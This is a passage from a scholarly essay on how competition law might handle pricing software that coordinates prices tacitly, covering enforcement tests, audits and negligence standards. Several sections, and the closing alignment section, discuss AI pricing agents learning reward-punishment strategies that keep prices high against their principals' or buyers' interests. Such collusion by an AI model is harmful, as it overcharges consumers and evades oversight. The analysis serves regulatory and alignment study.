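The text-message case reached Posner, who was by then a federal appeals judge. In 2010, before the customers had gathered any evidence from the carriers, his court ruled that their allegations were plausible enough for the case to proceed. They alleged, among other things, that the carriers had 90 percent of the market and exchanged price information at trade association meetings. The customers then searched through documents for three years. Their best find was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called the latest price increase "colusive," but the executive had no known contact with the other carriers. In 2015 the court ruled for the carriers.

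Posner had already changed his mind about silent coordination. According to Harvard Law School's *Fixing Price Fixing*, he predicted that people would recognize Kaplow's book as the definitive work on the subject. But in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, Posner (2015) rejected the book's central proposal, which was close to one he had made himself in 1969. He wrote that a ban on tacit collusion was not the law "and probably shouldn't be."

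Posner's main reason was that a seller wouldn't know what price it could safely charge. It might have to add a reasonable profit to its costs and be ready to justify the total in court, much as a regulated electricity company does. A newcomer to a concentrated market might break the law by charging the going price, and that risk could keep it out. Posner also described "sleepers," loyal customers who never shop around. Each seller may leave its rivals' sleepers alone for fear that those rivals will go after its own. If that restraint is illegal, a court has to decide how hard firms must compete for one another's customers.

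In *Competition Agencies and Price Fixing*, a note written for the OECD soon after the ruling, Kaplow (2015) answers that courts don't need to order anyone to charge a particular price. They can fine sellers for coordinating and leave them to work out how to stop, just as a government can tax pollution without telling a factory how to reduce it. Turner's complaint that the law would require firms to act irrationally also no longer holds, because a large enough fine changes which choice is rational.

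The standard formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. Buyers in the two-seller market lose 28 per round at a price of 6. If the authorities catch one case in four, the fine should be 112 for each round of coordination, or 56 per seller. Each seller's expected fine is then 14 per round, which is more than the extra profit of 4 from coordinating, so the seller does better at a price of 4.

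This answers the claim that no remedy exists well, but it answers Posner only partly. The fine works as intended if sellers know that charging 4 is safe and charging 6 is not. Sellers with a cost of 3 have done nothing wrong by charging 6, yet they may cut their prices or leave the market if they think a court will underestimate their costs. Kaplow considers this danger central. He would require strong proof and impose smaller fines where the measured overcharge is small, which makes mistakes rarer and less costly but doesn't eliminate them. Self-learning programs add a further difficulty, because the fine falls on the program's owner, who may not know how to make it stop.

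### Intervening without blaming anyone

Posner's objection is much weaker if the authorities want to change a market rather than punish the firms in it. In the UK, the CMA may be able to use a market investigation to remedy problems caused by coordination without proving that the firms reached any common understanding, tacit or explicit. Germany gave its competition authority a related power in 2023, under Section 32f of its competition act. After studying a sector, the authority can impose remedies for a significant and continuing disturbance of competition without showing that any firm broke the law. As a last resort, it can order a company to sell part of its business.

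Merger review works similarly, but the authorities act on a forecast. They can oppose a merger because of its "coordinated effects," meaning that the remaining firms would find it easier to keep prices up together, and they don't have to predict whether the firms would talk. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi 2007) gives the Arch Coal case of 2004 as a US example. Kaplow thinks that because the law does so little about silent coordination after a merger, merger policy has to be stricter and some efficient mergers are lost. Merger review also doesn't apply when two independent shops install new software without merging.

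Authorities can also use prices to decide where to investigate, without treating them as proof. Posner proposed this in 1971. Under his plan, the US Justice Department would first list markets that seemed suited to collusion, such as those with few sellers and a standard product, and then check them for suspicious patterns in prices and market shares. He admitted to "considerable doubt" that either step was fully practicable. Lopatka and Page (1995), in *Posner's Program for the Antitrust Division*, report that the department pursued several investigations in the late 1970s that drew on ideas like these, but none led to a case. Page had worked at the department and recommended one of the investigations, which looked into makers of electricity meters.

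Lopatka and Page blame much of the difficulty on the law, because prosecutors who found a suspicious market still had to prove an agreement. An authority with market investigation powers doesn't have to prove one, and it has better tools than were available in the 1970s. The CMA says it is screening for algorithmic collusion and uses machine learning in its wider screening work, though it treats the results as only one part of the evidence. A false alarm at this stage puts firms through an inquiry, which is much less serious than a wrongful conviction.

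These powers give up deterrence. Kaplow observes that if the worst a firm can expect is an order to stop, it will keep prices high until the order arrives. If an authority spent 100 rounds investigating the two booksellers and then changed the market so that the price fell back to 4, buyers would already have lost 2,800, and each shop would keep the extra 400 it had earned. Breaking up companies to make coordination harder can also be very costly.

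## The view that the mechanism decides

Harrington would deal with the two booksellers by outlawing certain pricing programs. Sellers could charge any price, and a court wouldn't need evidence that their managers had talked. Harrington defines collusion as the use of a reward-punishment strategy, so the offense would be setting prices with a program that uses such a strategy to keep them above the competitive level. The ban would be "per se", so a court that found the strategy in a program would not weigh the program's benefits.

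The proposal responds to the objection that a judge can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors. Turner raised this objection, and Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, repeated it in a 1988 opinion. Harrington thinks the underlying problem is that nobody can observe a manager's strategy, which includes plans for situations that may never arise. If A and B both charge 6 for ten years, no outsider sees the punishment that deters each from cutting its price.

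A pricing program contains its response to a price cut before anyone cuts a price. An expert can look for that response in the code, or feed the program an invented price cut and record what it charges next. A judge can then order a firm to stop using a program that responds that way, without telling the firm what to charge.

Suppose an expert copies A's program, holds costs and demand fixed, and varies only last round's prices. The table shows what three programs would charge next.

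| Last round's prices | Best-reply program | Punishing program | Fixed-price program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 6, B 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| A 6, B 4.5 | 4.125 | 4 | 6 |
| A 4, B 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best-reply program sets the price that would earn it the most if B repeated its last price. The punishing program charges 6 only if both sellers have just charged 6. The two are hard to tell apart after B's price cut, but after a round at 6, only the best-reply program undercuts B. The fixed-price program also stays at 6, but it doesn't respond if B cuts its price. Only the punishing program would be illegal, and the expert needs the first two rows to identify it.

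For some programs, reading the code is enough to work out the pricing rule. A Q-learner's table, for example, shows which price it currently rates highest in each state, so an expert can write out the whole rule. A deep learning program sets prices with a large neural network whose parameters are hard to interpret, so Harrington expects investigators to rely on test data instead.

Deciding which programs to ban is harder. Harrington suggests judging a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio:

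probability that the ban covers a collusive program / probability that it covers a competitive program.

Suppose a ban covers 80% of collusive programs and 4% of competitive ones, a ratio of 20 to 1. If 20 of the 1,000 programs in use are collusive, the ban covers 16 of them and about 39 competitive ones. So even a high ratio may not be good enough if collusion is rare.

Harrington is hopeful about reaching a high ratio, because the legitimate uses of pricing software don't depend on influencing rivals. Programs estimate demand, find the best price for current conditions, change prices quickly and tailor them to particular customers. Some of these uses even hinder coordination. A program that experiments with prices to learn about demand disturbs a settled high price, and rivals find it hard to monitor personalized prices. Harrington presents this as a first impression for researchers to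 check. They would simulate markets, look for properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive, and rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden.

### Three tests for three kinds of software

Sethi builds on this proposal with a separate test for each kind of software that can coordinate prices without an express agreement.

For a predictable agent, whose rules a programmer wrote, experts would read the code for rules that tie the firm's price to a rival's behavior. Sethi's examples include a rule that sets the price at 0.998 times a rival's and Amazon's Project Nessie, which the FTC describes in a lawsuit against the company. According to the FTC, the program predicted whether other stores would follow an Amazon price increase. If they seemed likely to, Amazon raised the price, and if they then didn't, the program reversed the increase. Amazon allegedly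 switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. Sethi infers that a court could order a firm to switch such a program off.

Sethi's version of this test is too broad. Sethi argues that tying a price to a rival's behavior contradicts competition, because competitive firms take the market price as given. That is true where many sellers offer identical goods, but in the two-seller market the competitive rule is to charge 3 plus a quarter of the rival's price. Harrington illustrates the idea with a ban on reacting to rivals' past prices in a very simple market, but does not recommend the ban in practice.

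The difference between a competitive reply and a collusive one can be a matter of degree. If B's program instantly matches A's price, A does best by charging 6. If B's program instantly charges 3 plus a quarter of A's price, A does best by charging about 4.29, slightly above the competitive price. An expert reading the code therefore has to judge both whether a program responds to its rival and how strongly.

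To test a digital eye, experts would run an isolated copy of the self-learning program in a simulated market and see whether it settles on a strategy of reward and punishment. The key test is to force one program to cut its price and see how the other responds. When economists tried this with Q-learning programs, the rival lowered its prices for a while, then gradually returned to the high price. Sethi compares the method to a video game experiment in which an agent seemed to have learned to collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

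A firm can't remove a learned strategy by deleting a line of code, and a replacement program may learn the same strategy. Sethi would therefore change the training, either by limiting how much of the past the program remembers or by adding a penalty for collusion to the reward it learns to maximize. The memory limit would have to be very strict, because the punishing program in the table remembers only one round. If both sellers use that program, a single price cut leaves them both charging 4 permanently, since each would return to 6 only after a round in which both charged 6.

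For hub-and-spoke software, economists would check whether the average price a vendor's clients charge rises as more firms adopt the software. If the vendor serves only seller A and recommends A's best reply to B, the price stays at 4. If B also subscribes, the price stays at 4 when the vendor works for each client separately, but rises to 6 when it coordinates them.

Harrington (2025), in *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*, developed a test of this kind for whether firms had coordinated their decisions to adopt a vendor's program. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, explains the two predictions behind it. If the firms have an agreement, their prices should rise with the share of competitors that subscribe, and if they have none, their average price should not change. Economists can sometimes make this comparison with public data,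 before a lawsuit gives them access to the program. They would have to rule out other explanations, such as landlords adopting rent-setting software mainly in cities where rents are already rising.

Harrington and Sethi would enforce their tests through different laws. Harrington would have the FTC treat the banned programs as an "unfair method of competition" under the FTC Act. Sethi would use Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which private plaintiffs can also enforce. In Sethi's view, adopting a collusive program is the avoidable extra step that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement. A firm whose program failed the test could still cite the program's benefits in its defense, but it would lose if it could have gotten those benefits without the feature that coordinates prices.

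Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the FTC, questioned in 2017 whether software needed special rules. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob." If Bob may watch competitors' prices and respond to them, a program should be free to do the same. Likewise, no court would stop gas station owners from buying binoculars to read each other's signs. Sethi replies that binoculars only gather information, which an owner can use to compete or to coordinate, while a program also contains the rule for using that information. Harrington's point about evidence applies here too, since investigators can test how a copy of a program responds to many invented price cuts but can't test a person that way.

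### One vendor for competing sellers

Harrington argues that shared pricing software is dangerous because it gives firms that are supposed to set their prices independently the same adviser. In Harrington's model, the vendor maximizes its clients' joint profit, so the harm comes from a shared objective and can occur without shared data. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits over such software have argued that a firm would give a vendor its confidential data only if it knew that its competitors were doing the same. Harrington disagrees, because each client usually gets back only a recommended price, from which it could hardly work out a competitor's data, and because the vendor's expertise may make the software worth buying even if competitors don't subscribe.

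In the two-seller market, such a vendor might need little data. Suppose it uses public prices and keeps A's sales figures in a separate file from B's. It raises both recommended prices from 4 to 5, and each seller's sales fall from 8 to 7 while its profit rises from 32 to 35. At 6, each profit rises to 36. At 7, each falls back to 35, so the vendor returns to 6. It has found the monopoly price without combining the files or showing either client the other's figures. A vendor that served A alone could use A's file to work out that A would earn 40.5 by dropping to 4.5 while B stayed at 6, and it would recommend the cut. Limits on the use of competitors' private data, like those in the US government's settlement with the rent-software company RealPage, would not by themselves prevent the first vendor's method.

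It is less clear that a vendor would choose this objective without being asked. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), Harrington modeled a vendor that designs its program to maximize its own profit, and found that outsourcing did not reduce competition. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), Harrington argues that a vendor may still have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its clients' support or even their knowledge. Harrington and Ortner (2025) explore this possibility by modeling a vendor that earns its money from license fees and can adjust prices to changing demand better than its clients can.

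If vendors do this on their own initiative, prices could rise with adoption even if the clients never agreed to anything. The adoption test would then detect a program that coordinates prices, but would not show that the clients conspired. A supporter of the mechanism test could still condemn the program, but would need a separate reason to punish the clients.

The same research complicates the claim that a program's useful features are separate from its harmful ones. A high recommended price tempts a client to cancel its subscription and undercut the others, but a client that cancels also loses the software's ability to respond to demand. Harrington finds that the more valuable this ability is, the higher the markup a vendor can add without losing clients. A court might still order the vendor to remove the markup without changing the demand forecasts, but it could not assume that useful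 software is less likely to support collusion.

Sharing data can also do harm. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) compare sellers that use a common vendor's program with sellers that design their own. In their model, sharing information lowers expected welfare when the sellers have a common vendor and raises it when they don't. The vendor's objective thus determines whether sharing helps or harms overall, but a vendor with the wrong objective does more damage if it also has all the sellers' data.

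Shared software is probably the easiest case for a judge to remedy. Fisher (2026) argues in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* that courts can order competitors to stop sharing a program that raises prices above the competitive level. That remedy isn't available for Harrington's two booksellers, because they don't share a program.

### Auditing a seller's regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), the computer scientists Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that doesn't require the program's code. An auditor uses the seller's data to calculate its regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned with different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. If A and B both charge 6, A earns 36 per round but could have earned 40.5 by charging 4.5, so its regret is 4.5 per round. If both charge 4, A's regret is zero.

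The calculation works because it holds the rivals' prices fixed, which excludes any later punishment, so a colluding seller's restraint shows up as lost profit. A competing seller has taken whatever gain was available against its rivals' actual prices, which is why low regret is a sign of competition.

The audit uses a strict version called calibrated regret. The auditor groups the rounds by the price the seller charged and checks whether another price would have earned more in each group. Suppose B charges 4 in half the rounds and 8 in the rest, and A charges 4 when B charges 4 and 5.5 when B charges 8. A earns an average of 40.75 per round. Charging the same price in every round would have earned at most 40.5, so A has no regret by that simpler standard. But in the rounds when A charged 5.5, a price of 5 would have earned 50 instead of 49.5, and calibrated regret includes this loss. The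 stricter version matters because a rival can manipulate programs that meet only the simpler standard into charging prices above the competitive level, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*.

The auditor needs a record of the seller's prices and sales that is varied enough to estimate what other prices would have earned. A program that charges 6 in every round provides no evidence about what 4.5 would have earned. Hartline, Long and Zhang want firms to be able to adapt any good program to collect the necessary data while losing only a little time and profit. They design the audit so that a program with low regret and adequate records passes, while one with at least twice the target level of regret very probably fails. The 2025 version uses the highest regret compatible with the data, so a seller can't benefit from gaps in its records.

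A seller that fails the audit has either passed up profit it could have made against its rivals' actual prices or kept too little data to show otherwise. A badly designed program can fail without threatening or colluding with anyone, and so can one that charges too little, since a price of 3 against a rival's 4 earns 30 instead of 32. Failing is therefore weak evidence of guilt. The audit is easier to defend as a safety standard that lets firms use any program whose records show that it responds sensibly to the market.

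A more serious weakness is that costs are private. Hartline and colleagues show that a program can pass the audit by pricing as if its costs were higher than they are. If books cost nothing to produce but both sellers price as if each book cost 3, a price of 6 is the best reply to a price of 6. Both sellers then appear to have zero regret while they split the monopoly profit. An auditor who could establish that a book costs at most 1.5 would find a regret of at least 1.1 per round, which might be enough to fail them. The audit therefore depends on cost estimates, as the outcome test does.

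### Choosing a test market, and designing around the test

An expert who tests the program itself has to choose a market to run it in, and that choice can determine the result. A Q-learner that gives enough weight to later profits learns to charge 6 against a rival that permanently punishes price cuts, but 4.5 against one that always charges 6. The firm's expert and the plaintiffs' expert could each pick a rival that produces the result their side wants, and both could report their results honestly.

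Much of this disagreement disappears if the experts switch off the program's learning and test the version the firm used. They then need to find out only how that version responds to a price cut, not what similar programs might learn elsewhere. Harrington suggests varying the rivals' prices across a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. This is manageable if the property being tested is simple, although the experts could still miss a punishment that occurs only in unusual conditions.

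The experts also need a copy of the program as it was when it set the prices in question, because a program that keeps learning may price differently by the time a court examines it. Harrington replies that the program's responses to rivals may stay fairly stable even while it adjusts other details, and that firms could have their programs tested periodically. A legal duty to keep dated copies would also help, at least for programs that firms run on their own computers.

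Firms might also comply with the wording of a ban while keeping the effect it was meant to prevent. Harrington compares this to lending software, which may still discriminate by race after its designers remove race from the data, because where people live and what they earn can serve as substitutes. A pricing program can similarly use its own sales as a substitute for a rival's price. Suppose the law forbids A's program to read B's price. A's sales are 12 − 2 × A's price + B's price, so if A charges 6 and sells 4.5 books, B must have charged 4.5. A's program can then punish B's price cut without reading B's price. Real demand fluctuates, which would make the inference less exact. A better ban would cover how the program responds to a rival's price cut rather than which data it reads, and an expert could check for that response by feeding the program the drop in sales that such a cut would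 cause.

Even a well-written ban of this kind would not cover every program that raises prices. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that pricing software can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion, and that a single firm with a superior program can start the increase. Harrington deliberately excludes such cases from his definition.

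## The view that deployers answer for what they could have foreseen

Harrington's conclusion that the two booksellers broke no law rests partly on the presumption that neither manager foresaw prices rising above the competitive level once both shops had adopted learning programs. Harrington therefore sees no "meeting of minds." A foreseeability test makes that presumption the main issue. A court would ask whether a sensible manager would have seen the danger and how hard it would have been to avoid. If the manager skipped an easy check that would have exposed the problem, the shop is at fault, even though nobody agreed to anything or wanted readers to pay more.

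Deployers are at fault when they put a program to work without enough care. An investigator therefore doesn't have to find a reward-punishment strategy, and the test can cover programs that raise prices without one.

### Carelessness, intent and strict liability

A person is negligent if they cause harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The standard is objective, so someone who never thought about a danger can still be negligent. Intent depends on what the defendant wanted or knew. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were.

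The difference shows up among managers who install the same copying program at shop B, after which the price goes to 6.

| What B's manager did | If the law requires purpose | If it requires recklessness | If it requires negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to encourage A to raise its price | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Wanted to save time, but knew there was a serious risk of higher prices | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
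| Never thought about the effect on prices | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if a reasonable manager would have checked | Liable |
| Tested the program properly, found nothing wrong and was unlucky | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

To decide how much care is reasonable, courts and economists often use a formula from the US judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is due if

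cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

A price of 6 instead of 4 overcharges buyers in the two-seller market by 24 per round, or 2,400 over 100 rounds. If there is a 30% chance of this happening, the expected overcharge is 720. Sellers are negligent if they skip a test that would remove the risk for 200, since that is less than the expected overcharge. If the test costs 1,000, sellers who skip it have done nothing wrong, even if the price does go to 6.

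A court couldn't know that the risk was exactly 30%, but it wouldn't need to, because the deployer should run the cheap test at any risk above about 8% and the expensive one only above about 42%. Whether the deployer should run a mid-priced test may depend on which losses the law counts. If the law counts only the 20 per round that buyers lose and nobody gains, the expected harm falls from 720 to 600. The deployer would then have to run a test costing 650 only if the law also counted the overcharge.

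Without liability, neither seller has a reason to pay for a test. Each gains 4 per round from coordination, so a 30% chance of 100 such rounds is worth 120. A seller that spent 200 to remove that chance would be 320 worse off.

Strict liability would also lead the sellers to run the cheap test. The two rules differ when the only test costs 1,000. Sellers would skip it under either rule, but under strict liability they would have to repay the 2,400 if prices rose. If the software saved them less than the expected bill of 720, they might go back to pricing by hand. Under negligence, they could keep using the software, and the buyers would bear the loss.

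### The machine, its deployer or no one

The law professor Salil Mehra argues in *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller* that the usual search for intent and a meeting of minds rests on a century-old assumption that people do the selling. Software "robo-sellers" will probably not leave the evidence courts look for. In *Algorithms and Competition*, Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017) report that commentators had proposed blaming the machine, the humans who deploy it, or no one. Capobianco and Gonzaga dismiss "no one" as unrealistic, because firms could then behave anticompetitively with impunity by acting through an algorithm. They are less sure about deployers, because the connection between a program's decisions and its owner weakens as programs become more independent. They expect liability to depend mainly on the facts of each case.

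Proponents of this view assume there is a wrong to assign when they reject the answer that no one is responsible. A defender of the agreement test would reply that two shopkeepers may lawfully follow each other's prices, so there is no wrong to punish when their programs do the same. Those who blame deployers therefore need a separate reason to find them at fault.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare an AI program to an agent that acts for someone else, has no intentions of its own and puts other people at risk. They argue that the people behind the program should answer for those risks, and should not owe less care because they used a program instead of a person. They would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely,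 knowingly or recklessly, they would require those who design, maintain and use a program to act reasonably.

They argue that the law examines people's actual states of mind mainly to protect liberty. A speaker who fears punishment for an honest mistake may say nothing, and the public then loses valuable speech. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and feels no fear.

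One of their examples is a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They compare the model's designer to the maker of a defective product. The designer should choose training material carefully, test for dangers and keep updating the system as new problems appear, and a warning to users would not excuse a bad design. They reject a comparison with a careless journalist, and they see no sense in asking whether the model was malicious.

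This argument is less convincing for pricing than for defamation. Liability can't deter a program from useful conduct, but it can deter the manager who decides whether to install it, and the Supreme Court raised this concern about businesses in *Gypsum*. The principle that software shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care also supports Ayres and Balkin's standard less than it seems to. A human clerk who silently matches a rival's price breaks no law, so a shop that replaces the clerk with a program hasn't escaped a duty, and their standard would create a new one.

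Their presumption of intent would not establish a price-fixing agreement either, because two separate intentions to raise prices are not a commitment. In a criminal case, a mandatory presumption based on the effect on prices would also conflict with *Gypsum*. The negligence part of their proposal is more useful here because it requires neither intent nor agreement.

Some scholars doubt that AI agents are best described as lacking intentions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which agents persist in pursuing goals and form strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Their approach relies on rules on agency and attribution and doesn't make AI systems legal persons. It doesn't weaken the case for holding deployers responsible, because a deployer who knows that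 an agent will pursue its target persistently has more reason to check how it might do so.

### Schwartz's duty of care

Schwartz applies negligence to the gullible agent, a program that simply tracks a rival's price. Schwartz would require firms to make sure that their pricing programs are not unreasonably prone to follow prices above the competitive level.

One reason to blame B, the copier, is that A has only chosen the most profitable price given how B behaves, which is what Turner thought any rational seller would do. Blaming B may still seem odd, because A has the more capable program and leads when B copies it and the price goes to 6. The FTC's case over Project Nessie likewise targets Amazon, not the stores that followed its prices.

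Schwartz also doubts that regulators could stop A's program from learning to lead. Hiding competitors' prices from it would deprive shoppers of many of the benefits of fast pricing and probably wouldn't work. To penalize it for influencing a rival, regulators would have to distinguish a price increase meant to lead B from one meant to find out what customers will pay.

B's program is easier to fix. A person who copies prices by hand will notice when the result is absurd. One of the two sellers in the runaway bidding over the fly book cut its price to $106.25 after realizing the price had passed $23 million. A simple copying program has no such check, so Schwartz thinks a firm that chooses one takes on a risk that manual pricing doesn't have and should reduce that risk.

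This duty is modeled on recent proposals to make software developers liable for programs that outsiders can take over too easily, even though a hacker does the damage. In pricing, the manipulator is a rival's program rather than a hacker. Both duties have to adapt as manipulators become more capable, and the technology industry already has experience with security standards that balance the risk against the cost of reducing it.

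The two cases differ in who benefits. A company usually suffers when hackers break in, so it has its own reason to improve its security. Seller B, however, earns more when A's program leads it to a price of 6. B is therefore unlikely to fix its program without legal pressure, even after its manager discovers what is happening.

Schwartz would start with a narrow rule that counts a program as gullible if it reacts to competitors' prices but never checks for deadweight loss. Deadweight loss is the value lost when a high price drives away customers who would have paid more than the product costs to supply. In practice, such a program doesn't detect when a lower price would earn it more. For example, when A charges 6, B would earn more by charging 4.5. If B instead used a program that instantly chose the most profitable reply, A would earn the most by charging about 4.29, so a modest improvement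 in one program would remove most of the price increase.

Congress would probably have to create the duty. The FTC already uses its consumer protection powers to make companies secure their data, but Schwartz sees little basis for extending those powers to copied prices. Ordinary negligence law also fits poorly, because the general duty that Ayres and Balkin cite concerns physical harm. Schwartz would prefer that only the FTC enforce the duty, because private lawsuits would let many parties enforce an untried rule. The duty could apply to both the firms that use a program and the vendors that supply it. Following an industry standard would be evidence, but not conclusive proof, of reasonable care.

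The duty would also make it easier to deal with firms that choose a copying program in the hope of leading prices up. They can plausibly deny that motive, but nobody would have to prove it under this duty.

One of the three objections Schwartz considers is that small shops might give up useful software. Schwartz replies that most of them use programs supplied by large marketplaces, which profit from more sales and so have an incentive to offer programs that comply. The reply seems right as long as a compliant program costs little to build.

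Another objection is that the duty might drive sellers to the same few vendors. Schwartz answers that the market for these programs is probably concentrated already, that any competent vendor can do better than pure copying, and that the danger of similar programs coordinating more easily is largely speculative. The last point underestimates the problem, because a single vendor could raise prices for all its clients, as in Harrington's model, without their programs having to coordinate with one another. The duty would therefore need to come with rules for shared vendors.

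The third objection is that nobody can say exactly where gullibility begins. Matching prices don't settle it, because prices also match under perfect competition. Schwartz's narrow rule avoids most of this difficulty and would still cover nearly all the repricing programs that Amazon, Walmart's marketplace and the vendor Repricer currently offer. But it doesn't cover the two booksellers, because their programs compare the profits from different pricing rules, and readers could still end up paying 6. Schwartz accepts that programs able to coordinate by themselves remain an open problem, but thinks they don't exist yet.

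### Foreseeability in existing law

European courts already consider what firms knew or could have foreseen when competitors share a supplier. *Case C-74/14, Eturas* (2016) concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that sold trips through a common online booking system. The system's administrator told them in a message that it would cap their discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. The EU Court of Justice ruled that a court may presume that an agency that knew of the message took part in a concerted practice, according to a quotation from the ruling by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency. The agency can rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap or reporting it to the authorities.

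The presumption has limits. The law firm Willkie, in *the court rules on the burden of proof* (2016), explains that a court can't infer that an agency knew about the message merely because the administrator sent it. The presumption of innocence requires other consistent evidence. An agency can also defend itself by showing that it regularly gave larger discounts than the cap allowed, and courts may not demand excessive or unrealistic steps. Under *Eturas*, courts therefore punish firms that knew about the message and went along with it. An agency that carelessly never opened its messages might escape liability, though a negligence rule would naturally cover it.

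The Court came closer to a negligence standard later that year in *VM Remonts*. A Latvian company had hired outside help to prepare a bid to supply food to educational institutions. Without the company's knowledge, a subcontractor used the company's prices to prepare two competitors' bids, one about 5% below the company's and the other about 5% below that. The Court held that a company can be liable for an independent contractor's conduct if it directed or controlled the contractor, or if it knew of the anticompetitive plan and intended to contribute. It can also be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts of its competitors and the contractor, and was prepared to accept the risk.

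Requiring acceptance of the risk makes this standard harder for plaintiffs to meet than ordinary negligence. A manager who never thought about the danger has hardly accepted it, although a court might infer acceptance from obvious warning signs.

In its 2026 advice, the CMA tells UK businesses that they may be breaking the law if they "can reasonably expect" that a pricing recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told them so. A business may need to audit a program's data and methods, whether it built or bought the program. The CMA adds that a traditional audit may not be enough for a language model, and that firms should consider testing how the model responds to differently worded instructions and explicitly instructing it not to collude. Vendors can also be liable, for example if they use confidential information from rival clients to recommend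 prices to each of them. UK authorities can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking competition law.

New York's 2025 law on software that coordinates rents among competing landlords requires more than carelessness. It applies to people who act "knowingly or with reckless disregard." Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A landlord who had read about lawsuits over a rent program and subscribed without asking how it worked might be reckless. One who had never heard of the problem would be at most negligent, so the law would not apply.

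A careful client might also look at what a vendor's software does. Hovenkamp and Schrepel, in *Cartel Management Services*, argue that a vendor goes beyond supplying information and begins managing a cartel when it puts coordination into practice. The signs they focus on are delegated pricing, default settings, monitoring and inducements to comply. A client can often see these features before signing a contract. Hovenkamp still holds that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do, so under existing US law these features help to show an agreement. Under a negligence rule, they would be warnings that a reasonable client should investigate.

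In all these examples, foreseeability connects a firm to coordination that other people organized or to a flow of confidential information. Two separate programs that learn independently to charge 6 involve neither, so applying a foreseeability test to them would extend the law.

### What a seller can be expected to know

Seller A can't inspect B's program, and A's own program may be harmless against some rivals and not others. A court could account for this uncertainty in the risk estimate. Suppose that half the programs B might be using would combine with A's to raise the price 60% of the time, and the other half never would. A's risk is then 30%, and A would have to run the 200 test even without knowing which program B uses. Drivers likewise have to allow for traffic they can't see around a corner, but people have long experience of traffic, whereas A may have no reliable information about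 which programs its rivals use or how they would interact with its own.

Even after the harm has occurred, each seller can blame the other. A copying program does no damage next to a shop that always charges 4, and A's profit-seeking program would not raise its price to 6 if B competed for customers. Under accident law, both can be liable, just as two careless drivers can both be liable for a collision that required the carelessness of both. Deciding how many precautions to require is harder. If a test by either seller would remove the whole risk, two tests cost 400 and achieve no more than one. Schwartz's proposal avoids this waste by assigning the duty to the seller with the copying program, which is cheap to improve. When both sellers use equally capable learning programs, it is not obvious which of them should have the duty.

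Small sellers often buy ready-made tools and lack the skill to test them, so under the formula the duty to test falls on the vendor. A test that costs 1,000 isn't required in a single market where the expected overcharge is 720. But if a vendor supplies the same program in 50 similar markets, the expected overcharge is 36,000, and the test is clearly required as long as its result applies to all of them. Ayres and Balkin would likewise make those who host a program for others responsible for its foreseeable risks, and where several companies build a system in stages, each would owe a duty that fits its role. A seller could still be at fault if it ignored the vendor's instructions or switched off a safeguard.

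More becomes foreseeable as evidence accumulates. In 2017, Capobianco and Gonzaga wrote that machines teaching themselves to collude might sound like science fiction, and that nobody had tested the idea in real markets. By 2026, the CMA cited market studies, as well as experiments in which language-model agents reached prices above competitive levels in simulated markets. A manager who could honestly have pleaded ignorance in 2017 would have a much weaker excuse now. Critics can fairly object that each new paper might extend liability without a legislature voting on it, and that a bookseller can't be expected to read economics journals.

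Schwartz replies that the standard of care already changes with technology in medicine and car safety. A court should judge a firm by what a reasonable firm in its position knew at the time, but a program that runs for years may need new checks as knowledge improves. Regulators could make this manageable by publishing specific precautions for small firms and leaving vendors to follow the research. A general warning that algorithms might collude is less helpful, because a shop can't use it to judge whether its own program is likely to do so in its market.

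Under rules based on intent, a manager who tests a program and discovers a 30% risk is in a worse legal position than one who never tests it. A duty to check also removes this advantage of ignorance, because failing to test can itself be negligent. A manager who runs the test, sees the risk and uses the program anyway is reckless, which is a more serious fault than negligence.

A negligence rule also partly answers Posner's complaint that sellers wouldn't know which prices were safe to charge. A shop that keeps a dated record of a proper test has a defense even if prices later rise. But buyers who sue a careless shop would still have to estimate the competitive price to prove how much it overcharged them. If both shops were careful, buyers who paid 2,400 too much would get nothing back.

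## The view that the agents' own aims decide

AI alignment researchers study whether AI systems follow the wishes of their principals, the people the systems are supposed to serve. So they ask about the agent's own aims as well as those of the manager who installed it. A pricing agent might keep prices high because its owner told it to, because it worked out that doing so is profitable, or by accident.

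Alignment researchers disagree about how to judge harm that no agent aimed at. Some call coordination misbehavior only when the agents work together toward something their principals don't want. Others count any harmful group outcome as a failure, because the people it hurts are no better off if every agent meant well. The first view requires a way to tell what a machine is aiming at, preferably without assuming that it has a mind like a person's.

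### A test for what a machine intends

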